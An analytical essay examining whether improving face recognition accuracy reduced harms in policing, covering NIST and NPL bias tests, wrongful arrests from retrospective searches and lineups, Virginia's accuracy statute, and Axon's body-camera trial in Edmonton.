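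Whether the gaps shrank seems to have depended on whether a company worked on them. Klare told the Federation that NIST's demographic results had helped ROC find and reduce particular differences. Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms* relayed Idemia's 2022 announcement that its false match rates were nearly identical across groups, the most even among the 100 most accurate algorithms. In 2019 Grother and colleagues said they planned to report results in a way that would push developers towards equal false positive rates, and the demographic table does that. Publishing the gaps may have done more to close them than the general improvement in accuracy did, though SenseTime's gap widened while the results were being published.

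### The 2023 test of London's software

Police forces don't record misses, but the National Physical Laboratory measured them once, in a test that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police commissioned (Mansfield, 2023, *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*). In the summer of 2022, 405 volunteers, most of them film extras and some of them police cadets, joined the crowds at five live deployments in London and Cardiff and walked past the cameras about 4,000 times. The laboratory later replayed the video against a watchlist of 178,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White men and women. The watchlist was some 20 times larger than any the police had used, because a small one would have produced too few false matches to compare.

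This table gives the results at the laboratory's initial camera settings. The last three columns count volunteers whom the software matched to a stranger at least once.

| Match threshold | Volunteers' walks that the software missed | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 6% | 8 | 22 | 3 |
| 0.58 | 12% | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 15% | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 18% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.64 | 21% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

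At a threshold of 0.56, the software falsely matched about 20% of the Black volunteers and 2% of the White ones, a difference that Mansfield found statistically significant. As the threshold rose, the gap shrank and the false matches disappeared, first for White volunteers and last for Black volunteers, but the misses more than tripled. After the laboratory adjusted the face detection settings, the software at 0.60 missed only 11% of walks and falsely matched seven people, four Asian and three Black. Mansfield judged that the imbalance at 0.60 was not statistically significant and recommended that police use 0.60 or above.

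Better software had made that advice easier to follow. In police trials, earlier versions of the same product had missed about 28% of people while producing a false alert for one passer-by in 1,000. The new version missed 21% even at a threshold of 0.64. Conditions in the trials differed, but the police could apparently choose a threshold that produced no false matches in the test and still detect more people than before.

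Readers drew opposite conclusions from these results. ID Tech's *Does LFR Have a Racial Bias?*, a trade press article, concluded that at the Met's settings "bias was eliminated from the system". Big Brother Watch (2023) took them as confirmation that the technology has significant race and sex biases, which police can mitigate through settings. Big Brother Watch's reading fits the data better, because the software still scored Black strangers as more alike, and the threshold only kept most of those scores from producing an alert.

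The lack of a statistically significant difference is also weaker evidence of equity than it seems. Mansfield's criteria count a system as equitable if the difference between groups is not significant, so a smaller test is easier to pass. There were only seven false matches, but none involved White volunteers, who accounted for 45% of the walks. If everyone had faced the same risk, that would have happened only about 2% of the time. Choosing this comparison after seeing the result makes the evidence look stronger than it is, but the result still hardly supports the word "eliminated".

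The clean result at 0.64 is also limited by the size of the test. With 4,000 walks by 405 people, the test could not have detected a false alert rate as low as the Met's own at that setting in 2026, let alone compared rates between groups. The National Physical Laboratory (2026) reused the 2022 recordings to test another company's live system, Corsight's Apollo 4. This allows a fair comparison with NEC's software, but the results depend on the same small set of volunteers.

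In the laboratory's test of retrospective searches, all of the roughly 4,000 searches put the right person first, so there were no differences between groups. The police forces' own summary, *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology*, reported no demographic variation. But that result covers only searches for people who were in the gallery, using recent photographs of decent quality. When Mansfield looked at the scores for strangers, 17 volunteers had at least one score of 0.56 or more, and 11 of them were Black. A detective searching for someone the police have never photographed would see those strangers at the top of the list. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that a different tool, on the Police National Database, misidentified Black and Asian people and women far more often than white men.

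The laboratory's work also came late. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Greater public understanding and oversight still required over police use* (2023) pointed out that the Met had run its ten trials from 2016 to 2019 at a threshold of 0.55, below the level at which the group difference became significant. The comparison is rough, because score scales often change between versions of a product. If the comparison holds, people who objected to biased live cameras in those years were right about the system then in use, although nobody had measured its bias.

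### Eight of ten false alerts in London

Eight of the ten people falsely flagged in the Met's 2024–25 figures were Black, which Big Brother Watch called disturbing. According to the BBC, the Met replied that the sample was very small and that any imbalances were "not statistically significant".

Whether the Met's statement is true depends on who walked past the cameras, which is hard to establish afterwards because the Met deletes the biometric data of people who raise no alert. If half the passers-by were Black, chance alone would produce eight or more Black people among ten false alerts about 5% of the time. If 40% were Black, the probability would be about 1%, and if 30% were, less than 0.2%. The statement is therefore true only if Black people made up about half of the crowds. That may be so in some places where the vans park, but it seems unlikely across all of London.

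Ten false alerts can reveal a large gap but are too few to measure it with any precision. When eight of the ten involve Black people, the usual 95% confidence interval for the long-run share of Black people among false alerts runs from 44% to 97%. If a quarter of passers-by were Black, their risk of a false alert would be anywhere from about 2.4 times to over 100 times that of others. The central estimate would be 12 times, with one false alert for about every 94,000 Black passers-by and one for every 1.1 million others. The absolute risk to any one person is tiny in both groups.

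The ten cases also cannot show the cause. The algorithm may score Black strangers as more alike, as it did in the laboratory. But a watchlist with many Black men on it would have a similar effect even if the software treated everyone equally. To separate the two causes, we would need to know the make-up of both the watchlist and the crowd.

Estimating the share of Black people among false alerts to within ten percentage points would take about 60 false alerts, or nearly three years at the Met's 2026 rate. A new algorithm or threshold during that time would restart the count. Each improvement in accuracy also lengthens the wait, because fewer false alerts provide less evidence about who is wrongly flagged.

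## How people use matches, and why wrongful arrests continued

When a live camera in London flags the wrong woman, an officer can look at her and ask her name. In a retrospective search, the person isn't there. Police have a picture of an unknown person, the software returns some names, and several people act on those names in turn before anyone speaks to the suspect. The wrongful arrests that made face recognition notorious in the United States came from this kind of process, and NIST tests only the software's part of it.

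### From a camera still to an arrest

Robert Williams, a Black man who lived near Detroit, was the first person publicly reported to have been arrested over a false match. In *Peepers & Pixels*, Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues (2025) used the public court file from his lawsuit to reconstruct the search.

In 2018 a surveillance camera recorded a man stealing watches from a Detroit shop. The police had three stills from the footage, with few pixels on the face. Under guidelines the Major Cities Chiefs Association later published, examiners should first judge whether an image is good enough to search. The image was rated "poor" in the case record, but the Michigan State Police searched it anyway.

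Their gallery held about 49 million photographs from current and expired driving licences, state identity cards and arrests. Two algorithms searched it, one from ROC dating from about 2018 and one from NEC dating from 2011, and each returned 243 candidates. An expired licence photograph of Williams came ninth on ROC's list. NEC's list did not include him at all, and his current licence photograph, which was also in the gallery, appeared on neither list. The analyst chose the expired photograph, noting that several features agreed with the still but that the still was poor.

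The software had scored eight other images as more similar than the one that led to Williams's arrest. A benchmark that counts how often the right person ranks first doesn't measure how often analysts choose a lower-ranked image.

A detective then put the expired photograph in a photo lineup, which mixes the suspect's picture with "fillers", pictures of people the police know to be innocent. The witness, a security contractor who had seen the theft only in the footage, picked Williams. In January 2020 police arrested him outside his home in front of his wife and daughters and held him for about 30 hours. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

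British police follow a similar order. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, an operator checks the list that the software draws from more than 16.5 million face records in the Police National Database, and passes matches to the investigating officers. A government guide, *Police use of facial recognition*, says the operator is trained.

Better software affects each step differently.

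| Step | What a better algorithm changes |
|---|---|
| An investigator chooses a still | Nothing about the still, though more poor stills become searchable |
| The software searches, and the culprit is in the gallery | He is more likely to come first |
| The software searches, and the culprit is not in the gallery | The list still has somebody at the top, unless a threshold empties it |
| An examiner chooses a candidate | The culprit is on the list more often, but the wrong candidates may look more like him |
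| A witness views a lineup | Nothing, if the candidate is an innocent man who resembles the culprit |
| An officer decides whether to arrest | Nothing directly; a reputation for accuracy may make the officer check less |

NIST has documented the gain in the second row very well, but an examiner usually cannot tell whether a particular search belongs in the second row or the third.

### The lookalike effect

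When the culprit's photograph is not in the gallery, the top candidate is the innocent person who looks most like him. A larger gallery tends to contain a closer lookalike, just as the tallest person in a city tends to be taller than the tallest person in a village. The formula for gallery size in an earlier section gives the chance that some stranger passes a threshold. The lookalike effect is about how similar the closest stranger is, and it occurs even when there is no threshold.

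Suppose the similarity scores between one still and a gallery of strangers are independent and follow a bell curve. The highest of N scores will typically be at the level that any one stranger exceeds with probability 0.69/N. That is about 3.0 standard deviations above the average for a gallery of 500, 3.6 for 5,000, 4.0 for 24,000 and 5.6 for 49 million. The culprit's score does not depend on the size of the gallery. If he scores 5 standard deviations above the strangers' average on a poor still, he will usually rank first among 24,000 people, but about fourteen strangers will outrank him among 49 million.

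*What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements consistent with this. In 2024 Pangelinan and colleagues found that strangers' scores rise as a gallery grows, while scores for true matches hardly change. They also found that the number of people in the same demographic group as the person in the probe matters most, so only some of Michigan's 49 million images were competing with the thief's.

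A better algorithm raises the culprit's score relative to everyone else's. If he now scores 8, he heads the list even in Michigan. If he is not in the database, the highest-scoring stranger still heads the list, and the improvement helps that stranger only if someone uses it to set a threshold. If the stranger scores 5.6, a threshold of 7 would return the culprit when he is in the database and an empty list when he isn't. But a police force has to adopt that threshold, and a force that wants leads has a reason not to.

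The search results may contain another clue. Bhatta and colleagues, whom Argueta and colleagues also cite, suggest looking at the top candidate's other photographs. If the gallery holds several pictures of the candidate and only one ranks near the top, the person in the probe may not be in the gallery. Williams's expired licence photo ranked ninth on a list of 243, but his current one did not appear on it. In hindsight that was a warning, and noticing it did not require better software.

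### What human review corrects

Police and vendors usually describe the examiner as the safeguard against a wrong candidate, and the Major Cities Chiefs' guidelines call the examiner's review "arguably the most important" step. For more than a decade, psychologists have tested how well people do this task.

The older results come from weaker software. In 2015 White and colleagues gave professional facial examiners a probe and the eight most similar passport photographs from a gallery of more than a million, and the examiners were right about 70% of the time. In 2018 Heyer and colleagues compared lists of 10, 50 and 100 candidates and found that longer lists produced more false alarms and fewer correct identifications, even among Australian government staff whose job was to compare faces. Michigan's analyst had 243 candidates from each algorithm, more than twice as many as the longest list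 in that study.

Newer, more accurate algorithms made examiners worse at comparing faces in a 2024 study by Clothier and colleagues, as summarised by Argueta and colleagues. The newer software's lists contained more people whom examiners could confuse with the target. Examiners picked the right person less often when he was on the list, and were worse at rejecting the list when he wasn't.

The newer system may still be better overall, because when the culprit is in the gallery it puts him in front of the examiner more often, and that could easily outweigh the harder choice. When he is absent, there is no such benefit. The innocent people on the list look more like him, so the examiner is less likely to reject them all. The finding is therefore worrying for wrongful arrests, although a single comparison of algorithms can't establish how large the effect is in police work.

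Carragher and Hancock (2022) studied the simpler task of deciding whether two photographs show the same person. They gave participants the decisions of a simulated system that was right more than 90% of the time. The advice improved participants' answers, but across five experiments they never did as well as the system would have done alone. Participants overruled many of its correct decisions and often failed to correct its mistakes, even on pairs that people normally find easy. As software improves, its remaining errors are probably the hard ones, and examiners who miss easy errors are a poor safeguard against those.

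Poor images make human examiners less accurate, as well as software. Merino and colleagues had 100 people judge pairs of faces in which one photograph was sharp and the other had 5 to 30 pixels between the eyes. Forensic guidance suggests that software needs 64 to 128. At 10 pixels people were right 50.7% of the time, about what chance would produce, yet their confidence averaged 77%. At 5 pixels they were right 35.9% of the time, with average confidence of 70.7%. Merino and colleagues used difficult pairs and untrained volunteers, so trained examiners would presumably do better. But in an earlier test by Norell and colleagues, forensic experts' accuracy fell from at least 94% on the best images to between 45% and 54% on the worst.

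I think the confidence figures matter more than the accuracy figures for judging whether review protects anyone, because a reviewer who knew she was guessing could send the still back.

### What a lineup adds

If the examiner forwards a lookalike, a witness may still reject him. Argueta and colleagues ran what appears to be the first experiment on how often that happens and whether it depends on the gallery. They recruited 104 people from the University of Notre Dame and used real American mugshots, all of Black men, for the suspects and galleries.

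Each participant studied one photograph of a "suspect" and then sorted eight more into those that showed him and those that didn't, repeating the task until the piles were correct. After a one-minute break, the participant viewed a lineup of six photographs, one at a time, with instructions adapted from those of the police in Portland, Oregon. Some lineups contained the suspect. In the others, he was replaced by the innocent man whom the ArcFace algorithm ranked as most similar to him in a gallery of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 images. The other five photographs, called fillers, stayed the same.

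| The sixth photograph | Lineups | Chose that person | Chose a filler | Chose nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The real suspect | 102 | 54.9% | 14.7% | 30.4% |
| Innocent man from a gallery of 500 | 208 | 8.2% | 32.2% | 59.6% |
| Innocent man from a gallery of 5,000 | 208 | 8.7% | 34.1% | 57.2% |
| Innocent man from a gallery of 24,000 | 104 | 20.2% | 42.3% | 37.5% |

Choosing a filler does him no harm, because the police know he is innocent. The choices in the third column are the dangerous ones, and they more than doubled at the largest gallery. Some of them were guesses. If everyone who chose a photograph had chosen at random, one in six would have chosen the sixth. The actual share was about 20% for the two smaller galleries and 32% for the largest, so the lineup with the closest lookalike was biased against him.

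The experiment has real weaknesses as a test of the effect of gallery size. Its main result rests on 21 wrong choices, when the rate for the smaller galleries would have given about nine. Going from 500 images to 5,000 made practically no difference. The average similarity between suspect and lookalike on ArcFace's scale rose from 0.18 to 0.25 when the gallery grew tenfold, then to 0.41 when it grew less than fivefold, although on the bell-curve reasoning the first rise should have been larger. The largest gallery came from a later release of the mugshot collection, and two of the six suspects in that half of the experiment were new, so something other than size may have contributed.

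Argueta and colleagues also conclude that larger galleries make people more confident in their wrong choices, but the evidence for this is weaker. Average confidence among people who chose somebody was 5.8 out of 10 for the gallery of 500, 5.4 for 5,000 and 6.2 for 24,000, and only the difference between the last two was statistically significant. Those averages include people who chose fillers.

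It is harder to say whether the artificial setting overstates or understates the danger. Students who have just sorted photographs for several minutes probably remember a face better than someone who saw a robber for ten seconds a month ago, and real galleries are far larger. Both differences suggest that the danger could be greater in real cases, but the experiment didn't test either one.

Still, a witness's choice was weaker evidence in the experiment when the lookalike came from a larger gallery. A person in the sixth position was 6.7 times as likely to be chosen if he was the real suspect as if he was a lookalike from the gallery of 500. For the gallery of 24,000, the ratio was only 2.7. As with live alerts, the chance that the chosen man is the culprit also depends on how often the police had the right man in the first place.

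| Share of lineups that contain the culprit | Chance that the chosen candidate is guilty, gallery of 500 | Same, gallery of 24,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 23% |
| 50% | 87% | 73% |
| 90% | 98% | 96% |

A face recognition match and a witness's identification are largely the same evidence, though a detective may count them as two pieces. The software selected the man because his face resembles the culprit's, and the witness chose him for the same reason. A lineup works as a check only if the police had a reason to suspect him besides his face.

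### Porcha Woodruff and the Jacksonville arrests

In early 2023, Detroit police investigating a carjacking ran a still from surveillance video through face recognition software, which returned an old arrest photograph of Porcha Woodruff. Police also had access to two of her licence photographs. According to Argueta and colleagues, police put the older licence photograph in the lineup instead of the newer one or the arrest photograph, and the victim picked it. Woodruff was eight months pregnant at the time of the crime, but the victim's description of the culprit did not mention a pregnancy. Police arrested her anyway, and the charges were later dismissed. She sued the city and lost in 2025.

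Face recognition benchmarks don't measure whether a suspect is pregnant, but an officer who had visited Woodruff before seeking a warrant would have seen at once that she was.

The Florida cases that came to light in 2026 are similar. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports that police arrested a man named Dillon on suspicion of trying to lure a child away from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. He told them that he had been more than 300 miles away, and they countered with the software's match. Waagmeester's *Florida law enforcement relied too heavily on AI, falsely arrested a suspect* (2026) reports that the software matched him in 2023 and police arrested him eight months later, which left plenty of time to check where he had been. The authorities later cleared him. In June 2026 he sued the Jacksonville Beach police with the ACLU's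 help, and Action News Jax's *Southwest Florida man sues Jacksonville police after AI-error leads to arrest* (2026) reports that the suit also covers the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office.

In September, *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) described the case of a 38-year-old father it calls "Nick". Sheriff's officers arrested him after another faulty use of face recognition. The arrest cost him $45,000, and a court separated him from his daughter for a time. A judge ordered the authorities to expunge the case, but they failed to remove one police report.

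### Counting the wrongful arrests

In March 2025, Merino and colleagues knew of at least seven wrongful arrests in the United States after police used face recognition. By May 2026, the ACLU's list, which Argueta and colleagues cite, included more than a dozen, and CBS News gave the same figure in June. There seems to be no official register, so "more than a dozen" is about the most exact documented total available in late 2026. Argueta and colleagues name nine people, including Williams, Woodruff and Dillon, who were arrested after being mistakenly picked from a lineup.

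The known total nearly doubled in little more than a year, while the best algorithms were more accurate than ever. It would be a mistake to conclude that the technology was getting more dangerous per search. The number of known cases is roughly

known cases = searches × wrongful arrests per search × share that become public,

and only the middle term has much to do with accuracy. Suppose wrongful arrests per search fell fivefold between 2020 and 2025, in line with the fall in NIST's mugshot errors. That is generous to the software, given everything above. If police ran five times as many searches, the number of wrongful arrests would not change, and if lawyers and reporters also got better at finding them, the known total would rise.

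Wrongful arrests also come to light slowly. Dillon was matched in 2023, and his lawsuit came in 2026. Someone who is arrested may never learn that software suggested his name, and the case of someone who pleads guilty to get out of jail may never be counted. The known cases are therefore a minimum. They prove that the harm continued after the benchmarks improved, but they are not enough to calculate a rate, so a forecaster would have had no data series on wrongful arrests to compare with the accuracy trend.

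### The British inspection

Britain does count its searches. A November 2026 report by the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, covers retrospective searches by police forces and the National Crime Agency. According to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a summary of the report by the face comparison company CaraComp, police ran 291,341 searches in the year to 31 March 2026, and 74% of them returned at least one possible match.

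About 216,000 of the British searches, or 74%, returned a possible match for someone to consider. The rest returned nothing, so the system presumably applies some cut-off. A possible match can be a lookalike rather than the culprit, so the 74% doesn't measure how often the system found the right person. If officers wrongly pursued a candidate in only one of every 1,000 searches that returned a possible match, that would still be more than 200 cases a year.

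The inspectors found that some officers had "placed excessive reliance on potential matches" and made too few other checks. Records were incomplete, so a person could become a suspect without any note of why. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, and that forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted. Each of those photographs adds an innocent candidate to other people's searches, which increases the lookalike effect.

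The government had asked for this inspection after a test found bias in the database's algorithm. It said at the time that police were confident that their training and procedures protected the public from that bias. The inspectors' findings on reliance and records concern those protections. Nobody can say how often the protections failed, partly because records are missing.

The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, had reached a similar view in August. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that forces complied with the law better in live use than in retrospective use, and that the regulator wanted more senior oversight, training and record-keeping. British police appear to manage live face recognition, which draws the protests, better than retrospective searches.

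### Are these failures of police procedure?

Defenders of face recognition argue that police practice also contributes to wrongful arrests, and much of their argument is right. Merino and colleagues write that people who blame these arrests on face recognition alone misunderstand how police are supposed to use it, which is to support an ordinary investigation. In the known cases, officers often skipped ordinary steps such as checking an alibi or collecting key evidence. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) gives a similar explanation for the Florida arrests: police treated candidates as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest, when they were only leads. Police also arrested people on mistaken eyewitness evidence long before they had this software, and nobody has compared the rate of mistaken arrests with and without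 it.

The reply is strongest for the Dillon and Woodruff cases, where a simple check would have cleared the suspect. It is weaker for lineups. Participants in Argueta and colleagues' study followed a standard police script, and a fifth of them still chose the innocent man when he came from the largest gallery. Officers who follow that procedure correctly can therefore arrest the wrong person in good faith. Over-reliance also extends beyond a few detectives. Carragher and Hancock's volunteers had no case to close, yet they too failed to catch the system's errors.

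If police procedure causes the wrongful arrests, as defenders of the technology argue, then better procedure will end them, and the falling error rates in NIST's tests are almost no help in predicting when. Defenders who blame procedure therefore can't also cite the accuracy trend as a reason to expect the problem to end soon.

Some of the remedies have therefore been procedural. When Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in 2024, it agreed that its police would not arrest anyone on a search result alone, or on a lineup that followed directly from one. An Indiana law that took effect in 2026 went further. After a face recognition search identifies a suspect, police "may not conduct a lineup unless there is other evidence" that supports a belief in the suspect's guilt. Guidelines that Wells and colleagues published in 2020 had recommended that police have grounds for suspicion before any lineup,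 however they found the suspect. Argueta and colleagues think that a law like Indiana's might have prevented many of the known wrongful arrests, and they note that no federal law addresses the issue.

The calculation above suggests that the rule could work because independent evidence raises the share of lineups that contain the culprit. If that share rises from 10% to 90%, the chance that a chosen candidate from the gallery of 24,000 is guilty rises from 23% to 96%, a far larger gain than shrinking the gallery would bring. The rule's effect depends heavily on what Indiana's courts accept as other evidence. A phone record that places the suspect near the shop would help a great deal. A detective's opinion that the suspect has the right build would add very little, since the software has already selected for resemblance. The rule sets no accuracy requirement for the software, and it applies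 only when the police hold a lineup.

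## Rules that waited for accuracy, and what happened when it came

Indiana's lineup law applies regardless of how accurate the software is. Other rules depended on accuracy, and accuracy trends had the best chance of predicting decisions under those rules. Virginia set a minimum accuracy score by statute. Axon stopped work on face matching products because the technology was not good enough. British police chiefs tightened a setting after a laboratory measured bias. In each case, it matters whether anyone could measure the condition, whether it was binding, and whether the people it applied to followed it.

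### Virginia's 98%

In April 2021 Virginia barred local and campus police from buying or deploying face recognition unless a statute expressly allowed it. Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to amend the Code of Virginia* (2021) set no accuracy condition. It took effect that July, and eight months later the legislature voted to replace it.

The replacement, the Virginia General Assembly's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses* (2022), became law on 27 April 2022. It allowed searches for 14 listed purposes, prohibited real-time tracking of an identified person in public, and kept matches out of warrant applications. It also required the state's purchasing office to approve the software. An approved algorithm had to have shown "at least 98 percent true positives within one or more datasets" that NIST uses and that are relevant to the application, and "minimal performance variations"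 across race, skin tone, ethnicity or gender.

True positives are correct matches, so 98% means a miss rate of 2%. The clause sets no limit on false matches and no match threshold. In the invented test of twenty searches described earlier, the system at its lowest threshold would pass with 100%, despite seven false matches in ten.

Virginia Department of General Services' *DPS Directive* (2025) qualifies an algorithm if it reaches 98% on at least five datasets in NIST's verification test or three in its identification test. The law requires only one dataset. For identification, however, the department used the figures for the top-ranked candidate with the threshold at zero, a setting at which every product has a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 100%.

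The verification route does limit false matches, though largely by accident. Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* explains that NIST measures verification misses at a threshold that holds the false match rate to one in 100,000 or one in a million. NIST chose those limits for its own purposes and could change them without a vote in Virginia. Security Industry Association's *Virginia's New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022), a trade group's favourable account of the law, concedes that the NIST programme is not set up to certify an accuracy standard.

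Police often run old software, which accuracy trends don't reflect. The directive addresses this by telling forces to confirm with the vendor that the algorithm they use is the one that passed.

### How many systems already passed

Virginia's pass mark, a miss rate of 2%, had earlier been the target of the Face Recognition Grand Challenge, and the best verification algorithms beat it in 2006 on the Notre Dame portraits. In searches of 1.6 million mugshots, the best algorithm of 2013 had a miss rate of 4.1%, too high to pass, but the best of 2018 would have passed easily with 0.23%. If progress between those dates had been steady, the best algorithm would have crossed 2% around the end of 2014, more than six years before Virginia's ban.

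The number of systems that passed in April 2022 depends on which datasets count as relevant, which the law doesn't specify. Many must have passed on mugshots, since 28 developers had miss rates below 4.1% by 2018 and the leaders were at about a ninth of Virginia's 2% limit. But police often search with stills from cameras. In NIST's 2024 video test, even the best algorithm missed more than 2% of people in the sports arena, on the concourse and in television footage. If the state had treated those scenes as the relevant datasets, no product would have passed two years after the law was enacted.

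Virginia took the generous reading. Its list of June 2025 includes 15 algorithms from ten developers.

The second half of the clause is worse, because neither the law nor the directive specifies how small "minimal" is, or whether it refers to misses or false matches. The result depends largely on which error is counted. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* describes the measure NIST favoured in July 2022, which divides the worst-off group's error rate by the geometric mean across groups. A score of 1 means parity. Almost every algorithm scored between 1 and 2 on misses, but scores on false matches ranged from slightly over 6 to over 300.

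If the clause is about misses, then, nearly everyone passes. If it is about false matches, it is hard to see how anyone did. Corsight, an Israeli developer, scored 1.01 on misses and 20.63 on false matches, and two of its algorithms are on Virginia's list. (NIST's groups also divide people by age, which Virginia's clause leaves out, so the ratios that matter for the law would be somewhat smaller.)

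The Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council, which trained police, overstated the accuracy requirement in its *2026 Legislative Update* (2026) for prosecutors and officers. The update describes the requirement as 98% true positives across all demographic groups, but the enacted text does not require 98% for each group.

### Why Virginia changed its mind, and what followed

Better software can't explain the reversal. If error rates halve every two years, they fall by about a fifth in eight months, and the technology already exceeded the pass mark when the ban began.

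Lobbying and crime are better explanations. Clearview AI hired six lobbyists, according to Virginia Mercury reporting cited in Biometric Update's *Virginia facial recognition ban a signature away from being banned*, and their work partly drove the rewrite. A Clearview algorithm is now on the approved list. The Security Industry Association says that recent murders in Northern Virginia featured prominently in the debate, and that a retired police major told a committee the technology had helped in thousands of cases with "no misidentifications". Supporters also noted that the ban had never covered the state police, who could keep using the technology without any rules. Delegate Marcia Price, on the opposing side, cited the arrest of Robert Williams and asked why police should have the technology at all (Insurance Journal, 2022).

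The accuracy clause may have made it easier for hesitant legislators to vote yes. Leading products already met its condition, so it could do this without burdening their sellers.

Virginia's police barely used face recognition after winning permission to. The state police had DataWorks Plus software that ran a ROC algorithm, but they stopped using it in March 2024 and reported no searches from 2022 to 2025. The law also required a study of how accurate searches were across demographic groups. Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025) had no searches to analyse because local and campus departments reported none in 2023 or 2024.

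The department then surveyed 199 police departments and got 154 usable replies. Three admitted to using face recognition without reporting it. Two of them said a report could jeopardise an investigation, which the law accepts as a reason, and the third did not know about the duty to report. Of the 151 that had not used it, 132 had never looked into it, mostly because they had no money for it or had never thought of it. None of the common reasons concerned accuracy. At least one department has since started using face recognition. Biometric Update's *Virginia police dept launches facial recognition program under strict oversight* describes officers who submit a photograph to Clearview and receive a ranked list of possible matches.

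The 2022 act lapsed on 1 July 2026 under its own expiry clause. Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty*, as published that month, shows the 2021 ban back in force for campus police, and the expiry clause covers local departments too. The state police rules, in Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses*, came from the same act and had the same end date. The state police, the only force the ban never covered, therefore no longer have an accuracy rule.

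So only half of Virginia's condition was measurable. The condition was binding because police could not lawfully use unapproved software, and the state enforced the half about misses more strictly than the law required. We can't know whether the state kept to the half about group differences, because nobody said what would count as a failure. Someone trying to predict in 2022 when Virginia's police would next lose access could have found the answer in the act's last line, and NIST's results would not have helped.

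### Axon's six-year pause

Axon, which makes the Taser, is the dominant supplier of police body cameras in the United States. In 2019 its AI ethics board, an independent group of outside experts, advised it against putting face recognition on those cameras, and the company agreed.

Policing Project's *First Report of the Axon AI Ethics Board* lists "far greater accuracy" and equally good results for people of every race, ethnicity and gender as prerequisites for deploying face recognition. Once the technology met them, the board would return to the unsettled question of whether face recognition on body cameras could ever be ethical, which it had only begun to discuss.

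The board also would not endorse a product that customers could customise completely. It wanted evidence of benefits, and it wanted an open and democratic process before any jurisdiction adopted the technology.

On 2 December 2025, Axon's founder and chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a field trial in Edmonton, Canada. In his post, *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras* (2025), he summed up the 2019 decision as "not yet". He argued that the technology had become "significantly more accurate", that oversight was clearer, that police still wanted the tool, and that polls showed public support. The table compares the board's conditions with what the company offered.

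| The board's condition, 2019 | What Axon said or did, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Far greater accuracy | Said the technology was significantly more accurate, without giving an error rate |
| Equal performance across groups | Promised a focus on equity; told reporters that distance, lighting and angle can hurt accuracy more for darker-skinned people |
| A fresh look at whether the use can be ethical at all | Asked how to do it responsibly |
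| No completely customisable product | Axon tunes the matching, and each police force chooses its own watchlist |
| An open, democratic process first | Chose a willing police force, whose civilian commission had reviewed the plan |
| Evidence of benefits | Cited police leaders and polls; said the trial would have to show that benefits outweigh risks |

Accuracy is the condition Axon could most easily claim to have met, and benchmarks give that claim some support. Errors in NIST's mugshot searches fell fivefold between 2020 and 2025, which most people would call far greater accuracy. But the board was concerned about body cameras, which film moving people at awkward angles and in bad light, and it did not define "far greater accuracy" with a number or dataset.

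Equal performance is the condition with the least support. Daily Herald's *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*, an Associated Press report, includes Axon's statement about darker-skinned people. Axon would not name the company that supplied the matching algorithm, so outsiders couldn't look up its NIST results when the trial began. The supplier was Corsight, according to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*. In 2022, Corsight's miss rates were nearly equal across groups, but its false match rate for the worst-performing group was about 20 times the average. Its newer algorithms may well do better, but Axon did not say so in its post.

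Barry Friedman, a law professor and former chair of Axon's ethics board, objected to the trial. He wanted Axon to publish its evaluations and show that the technology had improved since his board called it unreliable. He also thought that police should not adopt technology with real drawbacks without a clear indication of benefit, and that the decision belonged to legislators and "certainly not" to vendors. Friedman could no longer hold the company to its terms, because he and seven other members had resigned in 2022 over Axon's plan for a drone armed with a Taser. The people who had promised to revisit the ethical question were therefore gone when Axon decided to go ahead with the trial.

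Axon has a reasonable defence. Nobody can find out how well face recognition works on body cameras without trying it on them, and Friedman himself said that a pilot was a great idea. Smith insisted that this was research, not a launch. The company could also say that it had kept to its pause for six years, though no law required it to. But it continued laboratory research during that time, and the board had asked it not to develop face matching products at all. Whether controlled research counts as development is arguable.

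Motorola Solutions, a competitor with access to the same technology, made a different choice. It told the Associated Press that it could also put face recognition on its cameras, but had "intentionally abstained" from using it to identify people proactively, for ethical reasons. It did not rule out doing so later. Both companies saw the same accuracy trend, so the trend can't explain their different choices.

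### What happened in Edmonton

Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025) describes a trial in which up to 50 officers wore the cameras from 3 December 2025 to the end of the month. When an officer started recording, the software searched for faces from the police database, but it sent the officer no alerts. Trained staff reviewed the possible matches afterwards. According to the Associated Press report, the trial ran only in daylight, the main watchlist listed 6,341 people with warnings such as "armed and dangerous" on their files, and a second listed 724 people wanted on serious warrants.

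With 7,065 people on the lists, the gallery formula gives a false alert for about one face in 140 at a false match rate of one in a million. Axon's promise to keep misidentifications "extremely low" therefore requires a much stricter setting, and Smith accepted that the system would miss some wanted people as a result. The silent design protected the public during the trial, but it also meant the trial could not show how officers behave when told that the person in front of them may be armed and dangerous. This matters because wrongful arrests have mostly come from what people did with a match.

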